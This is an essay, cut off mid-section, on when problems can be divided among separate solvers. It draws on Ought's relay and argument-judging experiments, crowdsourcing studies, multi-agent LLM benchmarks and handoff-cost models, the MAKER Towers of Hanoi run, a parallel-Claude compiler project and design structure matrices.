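Design rules help most with matters of choice. Someone dividing a research question can decide in advance what counts as an electric car, which currency to use and what form the answers should take. The solvers can also assume a disputed fact, but that doesn't make it true. They can instead work out the answer for each possibility and find out later which is right, but each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases.

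Describing a problem differently can also make it divisible, even though the designs and their ranking stay the same. In Marengo and Dosi's example with three choices, changing one at a time fails because the first two have to change together. Suppose we replace the second choice with the question "Are the first two settings different?" The answer is yes for both 010 and 100, so moving from one to the other now means changing only the first choice. Every design except the best now has an improvement one change away, so three solvers with one choice each will always reach the best design.

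We could find this new description easily because we had the full ranking. Marengo and Dosi point out that finding the best division is harder than solving the problem itself, and their own procedure starts by ranking every possible solution. In practice, people have to guess at a useful description and improve it as they learn more. Chuma, who studied the later history of chipmaking equipment, distinguishes "interim modularity" from the "ex ante" kind that Baldwin and Clark described, in which designers set the rules beforehand. Chuma uses interim modularity to explain how the Dutch firm ASML coped with rapidly growing complexity as it gained on Nikon and Canon from the mid-1990s.

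The effort of finding good rules is also easier to justify when people can reuse them. IBM's rules were used for decades, but rules made for a single unusual question are used only once. Design rules are therefore most promising for questions that recur in a similar form, provided that somebody keeps checking whether the links between the parts have changed.

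## Can people solve problems in small isolated pieces?

Ought began testing factored cognition on people in 2018. Its simplest experiment was a relay in which programmers took ten-minute turns on each mathematical puzzle. They left most of the puzzles unsolved, and researchers still disagree about what that means.

### The relay

Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe the experiment in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both a mathematical idea and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player, who had seen none of this work, then took over the document and the editor. The relay ended when a player computed the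 correct answer, which the website could confirm.

Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers working in relay spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Ought (2018), in a slightly earlier count, recorded 281 turns. One problem took 41 of them, so the other 39 problems got about an hour each on average. Most problems therefore received no more time than a single programmer might have needed, although Ought expected the relay to be much slower than working alone. The 10% success rate is weak evidence of what longer chains would have achieved.

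Prize Strings, one of the four solved problems, took three turns, each building quickly on the last. The task is to count the 30-day attendance records that would win a pupil a prize, if pupils lose the prize by being late more than once or absent three days in a row. There are about 206 trillion possible records, but to extend a record by one day, a program only needs to track whether the pupil has already been late and how long the current run of absences is. That makes six cases, so six running totals are enough. A player could explain this method to the next in a few sentences.

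Other chains came close. Seven people made significant progress on a problem called Empty Chairs, and 13 attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, later gave a bleaker account based on one participant's description. He wrote that players had about five minutes each (he was unsure of the figure), spent most of it catching up, and kept repeating earlier work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans also describe messy notes and players who struggled to get oriented, but they give the limit as ten minutes, and in their examples, players build on each other's ideas and code. A single player may still have produced some of the other three solutions alone.

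### Why most chains failed

Some of the trouble came from poor notes. The document for one problem became so messy that later players used their turns to tidy it. A player who commented on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and in a few cases needing all ten minutes to read them. The same player made the most progress when the task in the notes was self-contained, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which did not require understanding the rest of the problem.

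The longest chain might have failed even with better notes. Its 41 players spent nearly seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers, which involves counting the numbers of up to 40 digits in which neighbouring digits always differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. One line of their program failed to mark a number's first digit as used, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Goldhaber and Evans think the program was too large and complex for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code, so debugging was hard to separate from the rest of the work.

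The players also lacked feedback like the clicks of Simon's defective safe, because the website only checked final answers. They could have created such feedback by running the program on ten-digit numbers. Only one of these qualifies, 9876543210, and the faulty program would have missed it because the 9 appears only at the start. The next player would then have known that there was a bug, though not where it was. Ought lists writing such tests among three strategies that seemed to help. The others were keeping a list of tasks and using part of a turn to prepare the next player's turn.

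Dividing the work may not have caused all the failures. Some participants could not have solved these problems alone, and nobody ran a proper comparison with people who worked by themselves. Most players were strangers who took few turns. Ought found that people instinctively tried to get as far as possible themselves, and needed several attempts to learn to leave the problem in a better state for the next player. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said it was unclear whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

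### What the relay result means

Wentworth argued in 2022 that the players failed just as anyone who had worked in a real company would expect, and cited the result as part of a broader argument against dividing problems. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had predicted a poor result before anyone played, but drew a different conclusion.

Shah's prediction was about a Project Euler problem that Buck Shlegeris, who invented the game, had suggested as an example. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, counting the original. Shah expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long as one person, or over 1,500 turns, and thought it would probably never finish unless some player could solve the whole problem in ten minutes. A 45-minute problem seemed much more feasible to Shah, though perhaps only because the fifth player would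 work out the answer and ignore the first four, which is close to the story Wentworth heard.

Shah would have been much more optimistic if each player had had 30 minutes, even with somewhat harder problems, but could find no record of having said so beforehand. This makes sense if reading takes a fixed amount of time. A player who needs eight minutes to catch up has two minutes left to work in a ten-minute turn and 22 in a 30-minute turn, which is eleven times as much. Ought never ran the relay with longer turns, so this remains a guess.

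Shah also suspected that the players would have done much better with a protocol designed in advance. Every person has to learn a protocol separately, but developers who use one AI model for every piece only need to work it out once. Wentworth accepted this point and replied that if the case for factored cognition depended on it, testing practised protocols on people should be a high priority.

Shah recalled, without being certain, that Ought deliberately looked for the hardest cases. Ought certainly did this in its experiments with trees of questions. It gave some participants, called "oracles", full background information and had them answer the subquestions that would reveal least about whether dividing a problem could work. The other participants answered the more interesting ones. Failure on tasks chosen this way is weaker evidence against factored cognition than failure on typical tasks.

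The cube problem also shows why puzzles like these are an awkward test. A short program can solve it by sorting the digits of each cube and counting how many cubes share the same sorted digits. This idea fits in one sentence, so it wouldn't be lost in a handoff (when one solver passes unfinished work to the next through a note), but somebody has to think of it first. If no player does, the relay fails for the same reason each player would have failed alone. Shlegeris expected a much better result on routine programming with an obvious order of steps, such as building the visible part of a web app, and guessed that ten-minute turns would less than double the time it takes.

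The relay is good evidence that untrained strangers with ten minutes each do badly at mathematical puzzles. It does not show how well a trained team would do, or a team working on a problem with narrower interfaces.

### Reading a text through a tree of questions

Late in 2018, Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten people divided questions into subquestions. Nearly all the sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and participants usually had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups solved only a few. But Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time. It concluded that limiting how many characters a solver could read and write would work better than the 90-second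 time limit, which made people frantic.

In 2019 Ought switched from having participants produce answers in pieces to having them judge experts' answers in pieces. The trees of subquestions still grew too large. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes one with 42 subquestions that had not produced an answer to the original question after more than two months and 195 assignments by 22 people. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but most of the strategies that emerged were too specific to the rules of the game and the music reviews it used. Ought decided to have its own staff design the strategies and test them on much smaller trees.

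### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) reported the result in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim from a few subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument passed only if every step passed.

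Ought compared these full arguments with two simpler versions, one in which judges saw only the claim and another in which they saw the claim with quotations for and against it:

| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| A full argument, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

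The judges caught nearly all the false claims in the full arguments, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. The comparison between the last two rows matters most for factored cognition, because only the full argument divides the work. The difference between those rows is too small to show that dividing the work helped.

These figures also make the results look better than they should, because Ought chose the passing mark for each version after seeing the data. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the choice mattered a lot. Under the mark used for the bottom row, a single judge could fail an argument, but only by putting some step below about 23%. A more ordinary rule, requiring roughly three-quarters of the judges to put each step above 50%, rejected 12 true claims and accepted nine false ones when applied to the full arguments. It got 28 of the 49 claims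 right, compared with 25 for rejecting every claim.

Ought looked for the causes of these 21 errors and often found several behind one error. In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges had overlooked missing evidence, and in eight the steps were too complex. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no sentence in the review stated what was missing. Letting the expert write one sentence of explanation might have fixed this without showing the judge any more of the review.

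Other errors occurred when the evidence was spread across the whole text. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations that called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Details elsewhere in the review showed that they were older (one was a college graduate), but no short quotation conveyed this. The right reading of one sentence depended on many others, which is strong coupling. The evidence was also too indirect or ambiguous for a small argument in six of the 12 true claims that judges wrongly rejected. For example, a paragraph could make a film sound good without any one sentence praising it.

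Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections, so better preparation would have helped too. Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from 2022, reports that throughout this period, when an experiment failed, the researchers found it hard to tell whether they had chosen an unsuitable task or the method did not work.

### Fixed plans in crowd work

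Crowdsourcing researchers had already had some success dividing work among strangers. In 2011 Aniket Kittur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built CrowdForge, a system for Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for very small jobs. To produce an encyclopedia article, one worker wrote an outline. For each section, several others each found one fact, and another worker turned those facts into a paragraph. The program then simply put the paragraphs one after another.

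Five articles about New York City made this way took an average of 36 small jobs and cost $3.26 each. Kittur's team also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Other workers rated the divided articles 4.01 out of 5 on average, the individual ones 3.75, and the Simple English Wikipedia entry 3.95. The test was small, and the divided articles were much longer (658 words against 393), which may have influenced the ratings. The test still shows that strangers can divide some complex tasks and do at least as well as one person for about the same money.

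The article was easy to divide because its sections hardly depend on each other. A worker writing about the city's history doesn't need to know what another has written about its buses. But every later step depended on the outline, and one bad outline spoiled an article.

Software projects were harder to plan in advance. For *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine followed 22 workers in six online teams, each using a fixed workflow that divided a web development project into tasks. The workflows helped people coordinate, but they often stopped workers from changing the plan when the project turned out differently than expected. The researchers concluded that fixed workflows may never be able to handle complex work, because such work always needs open-ended changes of plan. Six case studies can't establish a limit that general, but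 they do show the difficulty Simon described in his example of the architect, whose problem acquires its structure only as the work goes on.

Letting the workers write the plan does not remove the difficulty. A system called Turkomatic asked crowd workers to divide a task as well as carry out the pieces. According to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a set of notes on the research, unsupervised workers struggled with the planning. Results were better for a range of tasks when the requester recruited more knowledgeable workers and could review and edit their work along the way. But the requester knows what the whole task is for, and Ought's design was meant to work without anyone keeping the whole task in mind.

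## When do several model contexts beat one?

Language models make it much easier to test whether dividing a problem helps. The same model can play every solver and also attempt the whole problem alone, which provides the comparison that Ought's relay lacked. Researchers can also count the tokens each arrangement uses to check that neither is allowed more reasoning.

In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic had a model split questions into subquestions and answer each one in a separate context. The model's written reasoning reflected more faithfully how it had reached its answers, but the method kept only some of the accuracy gained by reasoning step by step in one context. Since then, developers have built many multi-agent systems, in which several model contexts ("agents") share a job and exchange messages, with conflicting results. Two papers from 2026 prove that one ideal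 solver with all the information does at least as well as such a system. Yet a system from November 2025 completed a task of more than a million steps without an error by giving each step to a fresh context.

These results are compatible, because the proofs assume that a solver makes perfect use of everything in its context, and actual models don't.

### Why one context should win

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compare a model that sees the full context $C$ with a system whose final answer depends only on messages $M$ that agents wrote from $C$. If $Y$ is the correct answer, then

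$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I(Y;C)$ is the mutual information between the answer and the context, the amount by which knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. A summary can leave out facts that bear on the answer, but it can't add any.

The best achievable accuracy with $C$ is also at least as high as with $M$. A solver with $C$ could write the messages itself and then do whatever the last agent would have done with them, so it would be right as often as the multi-agent system.

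Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a similar result for any network of planners, workers and reviewers whose messages never run in a loop. The agents may receive outside information, such as search results, but an ideal decision maker that sees all of it does at least as well as the network. A reviewer can therefore raise the limit on performance by running a test, which brings in new information, but not by only rereading the same text.

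Ao and colleagues also show that if solvers report probabilities and are scored by a logarithmic rule, the expected loss from a handoff is $I(Y;H \mid M)$, the information about the answer $Y$ that is in the history $H$ but missing from the note $M$. For example, if the history settles a yes-or-no question but a reader of the note alone can be only 90% sure of the answer, the handoff loses about 0.47 bits. A very short note can still lose nothing if whatever it leaves out has no bearing on the answer, and it then provides the narrow interface that factored cognition needs.

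Both proofs compare the best possible uses of information, without limiting how long the single solver can think. In this sense of "information", a helper who works out 300 × 5019 adds none, because the question "What is 351 × 5019?" already determines the product. An ideal reasoner would not need the helper, but a person with 15 minutes might. Tran and Kiela explicitly assume "perfect context utilization" and conclude that a divided system could outperform a single model that uses its context badly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, adds that a limited model can gain from further work on facts it already has. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which arrangement is better for a given amount of computation.

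A message can also contain everything the next solver needs and still be hard to use. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes messages that determine the right action from messages that a model can act on. For example, "the first date allowed by both clause 12 and clause 40" determines the date of a meeting, but "1 June" is more useful. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) similarly reports that models can struggle with complete messages, and that shorter messages can require more reasoning from the receiver.

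The results of a relay experiment by Ao and colleagues look bad for dividing work. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly when given them directly. A relay of two copies scored 41.2%, a relay of three 43.5%, and a relay of five 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

But this relay could hardly have worked. In the three-copy version, the first copy was told to analyse the question in two or three paragraphs without answering it, and the others never saw the question. When the copies instead passed along a probability for each option, a relay of three scored 75.2% on 50 of the questions, compared with 58.1% for prose. Passing probabilities works much better, but it doesn't divide the problem, because the first copy has already chosen an answer. The experiment is good evidence that a bad handoff can ruin performance on an easy task, but it provides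 little evidence about tasks with good places to hand off.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela also tested their prediction on questions that require several facts in succession. To say where a novelist's spouse was born, for example, a solver has to identify the novelist, then the spouse, then the birthplace. They used four models from three families and gave every arrangement the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. Averaged over the models and two sets of questions, accuracy was:

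| Token limit | One context | Steps in sequence | Parallel subtasks | Different roles | Debate | Several attempts and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, no arrangement produced much useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single context was ahead of all the others. At 10,000 tokens, the arrangements in which several agents tackled the whole question had nearly caught up, but the two that divided it into steps or subtasks had not. Only those two divide the problem, so the results are less favorable to factored cognition than the overall comparison suggests.

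Dividing these questions among agents lowered accuracy, even though the interfaces look narrow, with each step passing on little more than a name. Tran and Kiela's analysis of the errors suggests why. On 1,175 questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single context correctly answered 124 questions that the sequence of agents got wrong, and the sequence correctly answered 72 that the single context got wrong. The agents considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes turned up the right answer but often led them away from the conditions in the original question. If a subquestion leaves out one of those conditions, its answer can be correct without helping to answer the original question.

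Damaging the context narrowed the gap and sometimes reversed it. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words given to one of the models with random ones, the sequence of agents did better than the single context. At 30%, the single context was still ahead. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic did not reverse the order. So dividing helped only when the context was badly damaged, though the test did not include the long history that builds up over a large task.

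Many earlier reports of multi-agent gains came from unequal comparisons. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single attempt by one model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts too. Multi-agent systems scored on average about four percentage points lower than baselines that had several attempts or a similar budget.

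One of the nine studies shows how this happens. Across 14 combinations of models and tests, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A vote among the five agents before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate lost some of the accuracy gained by making five attempts.

These debates did not divide the problem, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran one that gave each agent a different part of the evidence. The agents scored below chance on four-option questions, and below a control in which the messages had the wrong content. When the evidence is split, agents have to communicate, but they also have to recognise which facts matter to the others.

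### When a fresh start is worth a handoff

A model often gets less reliable as its context fills up. This is the main reason to divide a long task, but the proofs leave it out. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models a task as a chain of $L$ steps that must all succeed. A single context carries its whole history, so each step is slightly more likely to fail than the one before. A divided system starts each new context from a short note instead, but loses some reliability at each handoff.

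They measure risk as the negative logarithm of the chance that a step succeeds. For small risks this is almost the same as the chance of failure, and it has the advantage that the risks of successive steps can simply be added. Their example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | tokens that each step adds to the context | 400 |
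| $s$ | tokens in a handoff note | 300 |
| $\lambda$ | increase in a step's risk for each extra token of context | 0.000005 |
| $h$ | handoff cost, the risk added by having the note and not the full history | 0.02 |
| $L^*$ | number of steps at which dividing starts to win | 22 |

Suppose a fresh context takes over after every step. At step $t$, the single context holds $k(t-1) - s$ more tokens than the fresh one does, so its risk is higher by $\lambda$ times that number. Adding up these differences from the second step to the last, and subtracting the cost of $L-1$ handoffs, gives the advantage of dividing:

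$$D(L) = (L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k L - \lambda s - h\right)$$

For a task of at least two steps, this is positive when $L$ is greater than $2(h + \lambda s)/(\lambda k)$. The crossover, the shortest task for which dividing wins, is therefore

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, the fraction is $2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5$, so dividing starts to win at 22 steps.

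Handing off after every step is usually too often. If $m$ is the number of steps each context does, the best value for a long task is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, which is 4.5 in the example. Anchan and Sen's example also assumes a task description of 1,000 tokens and a basic risk of 0.002 per step. With those figures, the success rates are:

| Steps in the task | One context | Fresh context every step | Fresh context every 5 steps |
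|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

If a model's reliability doesn't depend on how full its context is, $\lambda$ is zero and dividing a task never beats using one context, however long the task is. This agrees with the two proofs. If risk rises at first and then levels off, dividing a long task is better only if the total risk that a fresh context avoids over its share of the work exceeds $h$.

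A single agent can also serve as the second solver by periodically replacing its history with a summary, which gives it a fresh context but still incurs the handoff overhead. So the number of contexts and when to start a new one matter more than the number of agents.

The model uses the same $h$ for every boundary, though in practice handing off halfway through a calculation is likely to do more harm than handing off once it is finished. Coupling enters the model only through $h$, since a later step that needs many details from an earlier one will suffer if the note leaves them out. Anchan and Sen can calculate when to divide once $h$ is known, but the formula doesn't explain why $h$ is small for one problem and large for another. Simon's account of weak links between parts is an attempt to explain that difference.

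### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen tested these predictions on invented ledgers. Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000 and lists transactions, each padded with administrative filler to about 400 tokens. The model has to give the new balance after each transaction. Most transactions are self-contained, but some refer back to earlier ones. A "release" returns money that an earlier transaction put on hold, and a "reversal" cancels an earlier deposit or withdrawal. Both give only the reference number of the earlier transaction, which is three to 12 steps back, so the model has to find the amount in its history or in a handoff note.

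The experiment used gpt-oss-20b, a small model with downloadable weights. In one arrangement, the model worked through the whole ledger in a single conversation. In the other, it started a fresh context after every five transactions, working from a note that was supposed to list the balance, any money still on hold, and the last 12 transactions.

To predict the results, they first measured how often the single context's steps failed as its history grew. The rate rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens of context to 71% above 36,000. They then measured the handoff penalty on separate ledgers by having the model do the same five transactions twice, once in the original conversation and once from a note. After correcting for the difference in context length, they found a penalty of 0.036 per handoff.

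These measurements put the crossover at ten transactions. Anchan and Sen then compared the two arrangements on 100 ledgers of each length:

| Transactions | Predicted, one context | Predicted, divided | Observed, one context | Observed, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

A ledger counts as a success if the model changed the balance correctly at every step other than a fee and every note passed on the balance unchanged. Fees are excluded because they are a percentage of the balance, so one earlier mistake makes every later fee look wrong. The divided system still got the final balance, with fees included, right more often than the single context at all three lengths. At 20 transactions, it was right on 64% of the ledgers, compared with 49% for the single context.

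The predictions were within nine percentage points of the results, which is impressive for such a simple model. But all three ledger lengths lie past the predicted crossover, so the experiment doesn't show that one context wins on shorter ledgers. The crossover's location is also uncertain, since resampling the data put it anywhere from 6 to 27 transactions and the likely range for the handoff cost included zero. Anchan and Sen chose their final analysis method only after all the runs were complete. They tested one language model, and a stronger one might decline much less steeply, which would move the crossover to longer ledgers.

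No transaction in this test referred back more than 12 steps, and the model had instructions to list exactly the last 12, so a correctly written note contained everything the next context could need. Someone who divides a contract or a research question rarely knows so precisely how far back the dependencies reach. Longer notes also had a lower handoff cost, 0.015 for notes that averaged 255 tokens compared with 0.077 for those that averaged 137.

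A long context doesn't always do so much harm. In an earlier test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before arithmetic problems. The same model's error rate hardly changed, at 5.5% without the extra text and 6.0% with the most, but its formatting got worse. An instruction at the start of the context asked for the answer on its own line, and the share of responses without that line rose from zero to 25.5%. Repeating the instruction next to the question would probably be an easier remedy than dividing the task.

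Every step in the ledgers depends on the history, unlike in the arithmetic problems. If that is why the long context did so much more harm there, dividing may help most on the same tasks that need the most careful notes. The ledger test suggests that dividing such tasks can work when the dependencies are few and known.

### Who finds the division?

In the ledger test, the researchers decided where to divide the task and what the notes should contain. Programs that make these decisions themselves have done much worse.

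Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six frameworks that design multi-agent systems automatically. A vote among one model's repeated answers beat them in nearly every test, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The researchers found that the automatic designs often also collected repeated answers without dividing the question.

One task was an exception, and only for a division designed by an expert. It hides the transactions of several investors in long tables of prices. In the expert's system, one kind of agent extracts the transactions of a single investor and another does that investor's calculations, while an ordinary program controls the order of the work. Anchan and Sen report the scores:

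| Model | Most common of several answers | Expert's division |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0 | 96.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.1 | 22.6 |

With GPT-5, the expert's division cost about $555 and the repeated answers cost $478. The six automatic frameworks gained at most 6.6 points on the same task and cost roughly two to five times as much as the repeated answers. The task evidently had an excellent division, but none of the frameworks found it.

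The division works because the investors' accounts don't depend on each other, so an agent that handles one investor needs only a short list of transactions. Transactions depend on one another only within a single investor's account, much as most of the heat in Simon's building flows within rooms. The model must also be able to do the pieces, since GPT-4o's tiny gain shows that dividing a task doesn't help much otherwise.

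Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared multi-agent systems across different kinds of task. According to Anchan and Sen, the comparison showed gains on some kinds and losses of up to 70% on sequential planning, where each action changes what the next one can do. Agents that work separately on such a task can easily make plans for a situation that no longer exists. Kim and colleagues also built a formula to predict when adding agents would help. It explained about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, which makes it useful but far from reliable enough to choose a design without testing it.

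### A million steps with a perfect note

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, the most striking success of dividing a task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. The discs start in order of size on one of three pegs, and the solver must move them all to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

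MAKER uses fresh contexts for every move. Each context contains the rules, the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and the model, GPT-4.1 mini, returns the next move and the new position. Several contexts answer each step independently until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. MAKER discards answers that are too long or have the wrong format, since these are more likely to be wrong. It completed the whole task without a mistake.

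The handoff makes this possible. Each disc is on one of three pegs, and its size determines its place on that peg, so there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible positions, and any of them fits into 32 bits. Even after a million moves, the next context needs only these bits, the previous move and the fixed instructions. A summary that lost even a little of this information would not have been good enough. In Anchan and Sen's model, a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each handoff would limit the chance of completing the task to about 35%, however well the contexts voted.

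Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the division and the strategy. They defined a step as one move of one disc, and in every prompt they included a method that works for any even number of discs. They say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. The models might have managed more by themselves, because this is the method they suggest most often when nobody gives them a strategy, but the experiment didn't test this.

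Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve this puzzle. MAKER shows that a long task doesn't need a long context if a short and exact description can replace the history. This is partly true of chess and bookkeeping, where a position or a balance makes much of the past irrelevant. But a mathematician halfway through a difficult proof usually has no such description to hand over.

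In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues also had models work out how to divide a problem. Some agents proposed ways to split it in two, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this until the pieces were small enough to solve. The results were promising for multiplying large numbers. This is a step towards factored cognition as Ought described it, although multiplication is one of the easiest problems to divide.

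### Sixteen agents and one operating system

Writing software is a more realistic test, because nobody can list all the dependencies in a large program before starting. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described one such project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Sixteen copies of Claude worked at the same time, with no agent in charge, to write a compiler, which is a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The finished compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

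At first the work was easy to divide. The agents had a large collection of small test programs, and each agent could pick a different one that the compiler got wrong. To avoid duplicating work, an agent claimed a task by writing a short file in a shared folder. Later, each agent could take a different small open-source project and try to get it to compile. The agents were all changing the same compiler, so their changes sometimes conflicted, but they were usually working on separate problems.

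This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. The test was whether the whole kernel compiled and ran, so all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Sixteen agents were no better than one. The kernel consists of many separate files, but the test made them a single task, much like Simon's silent safe.

Carlini made the task divisible by using GCC, an established compiler that could already build Linux. In a new test, he compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and an agent could narrow it down by handing some of them back to GCC. This let agents look for different bugs in different files.

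The division was still imperfect because some pairs of files worked when Claude's compiler compiled either one alone but failed when it compiled both, so the agents also had to search for such pairs. Testing one file at a time could not have found these failures, because they came from the links between files.

Carlini made the work parallel again by changing the test, without changing the kernel or the agents. The method required a compiler that already gave the right result, so that the rest of the system could stay correct while an agent examined its own part. People who rewrite an existing program often have something similar, but a team working on a new research question has no finished answer to take the other parts from.

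## How can one tell that a problem will not divide?

Carlini did not find out that building the Linux kernel was a single task until sixteen agents kept fixing the same bug. Some easier tests need only a list of the decisions involved, while others need a draft solution or a short trial.

### Listing the dependencies

A design structure matrix is a table with a row and a column for every decision in a project. A mark means that the row's decision depends on information from the column's decision. Steward (1981), in *The design structure system*, developed the method because design decisions often depend on each other in circles, which ordinary project schedules can't represent.

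Here is a matrix for a small music festival:

| Needs information from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Location | · | X | | X | | | | |
| 2 Layout | X | · | X | X | | | | |
| 3 Stage | X | X | · | | X | | | |
| 4 Power supply | X | X | X | · | X | | | |
| 5 Headliner | | | | | · | X | X | |
| 6 Other acts | | | | | X | · | X | |
| 7 Timetable | | | X | | X | X | · | X |
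| 8 Advertising | | | | | X | X | X | · |

The decisions fall into two groups of four, one about the site and one about the programme. If the list were alphabetical, the marks would look scattered, and the planner would have to reorder the rows and columns together until the blocks appeared.

Of the 23 links, 20 lie inside a group and three (13%) cross between groups. Two solvers could plan this festival separately if one reported what the headliner needs and the other reported how long it takes to clear the stage. Now suppose the festival moves into bars and churches across a town, so that many choices of act depend on the venue. If 14 links cross, they make up 41% of the total, compared with about 57% if links fell at random. The average decision is then involved in 3.5 crossing links instead of 0.75, so the two solvers would have to consult each other about almost everything.

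Links that run in only one direction do less harm, because one solver can finish and pass on the answer. Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993), in *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development*, therefore look for an order in which each task comes after the tasks it depends on. Tasks that depend on each other in a circle remain as blocks that people have to work on together. In the paper's 12-task example, reordering leaves one block of four tasks and one of three.

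One can tell how far this kind of division can go from the largest block. A matrix for a car's brake system had more than 100 design parameters. Engineers could set about a third of them in sequence, starting from the customer's requirements, but more than 30 others formed a single block. That block included building and testing prototypes, so each round of changes was slow.

Building a matrix of about 50 tasks takes someone who knows the whole process roughly a month, since 50 tasks have 2,450 possible dependencies. That is a lot of work for a question that someone will ask only once, and it requires the kind of person that factored cognition was supposed to do without.

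The method can make a problem look less divisible than it is. Eppinger and colleagues found that matrices often fill up with weak dependencies, which join all the tasks into one large block. They suggest grading each dependency by whether a task needs the information to begin, only to finish, or only to check that the results are compatible. They also treat a dependency as weak if the information is important but easy to predict, since a solver can start from a good guess.

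A task matrix can also make a problem look more divisible than it is. In one study, a matrix of 34 tasks for an engine component at General Motors showed four tight blocks, which matched the company's four existing teams. The researchers suggest that the teams may have evolved to fit the work. But they started from the company's own process documents, and documents written around existing teams could produce the same blocks even if the real dependencies were different.

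### Letting a program look for groups

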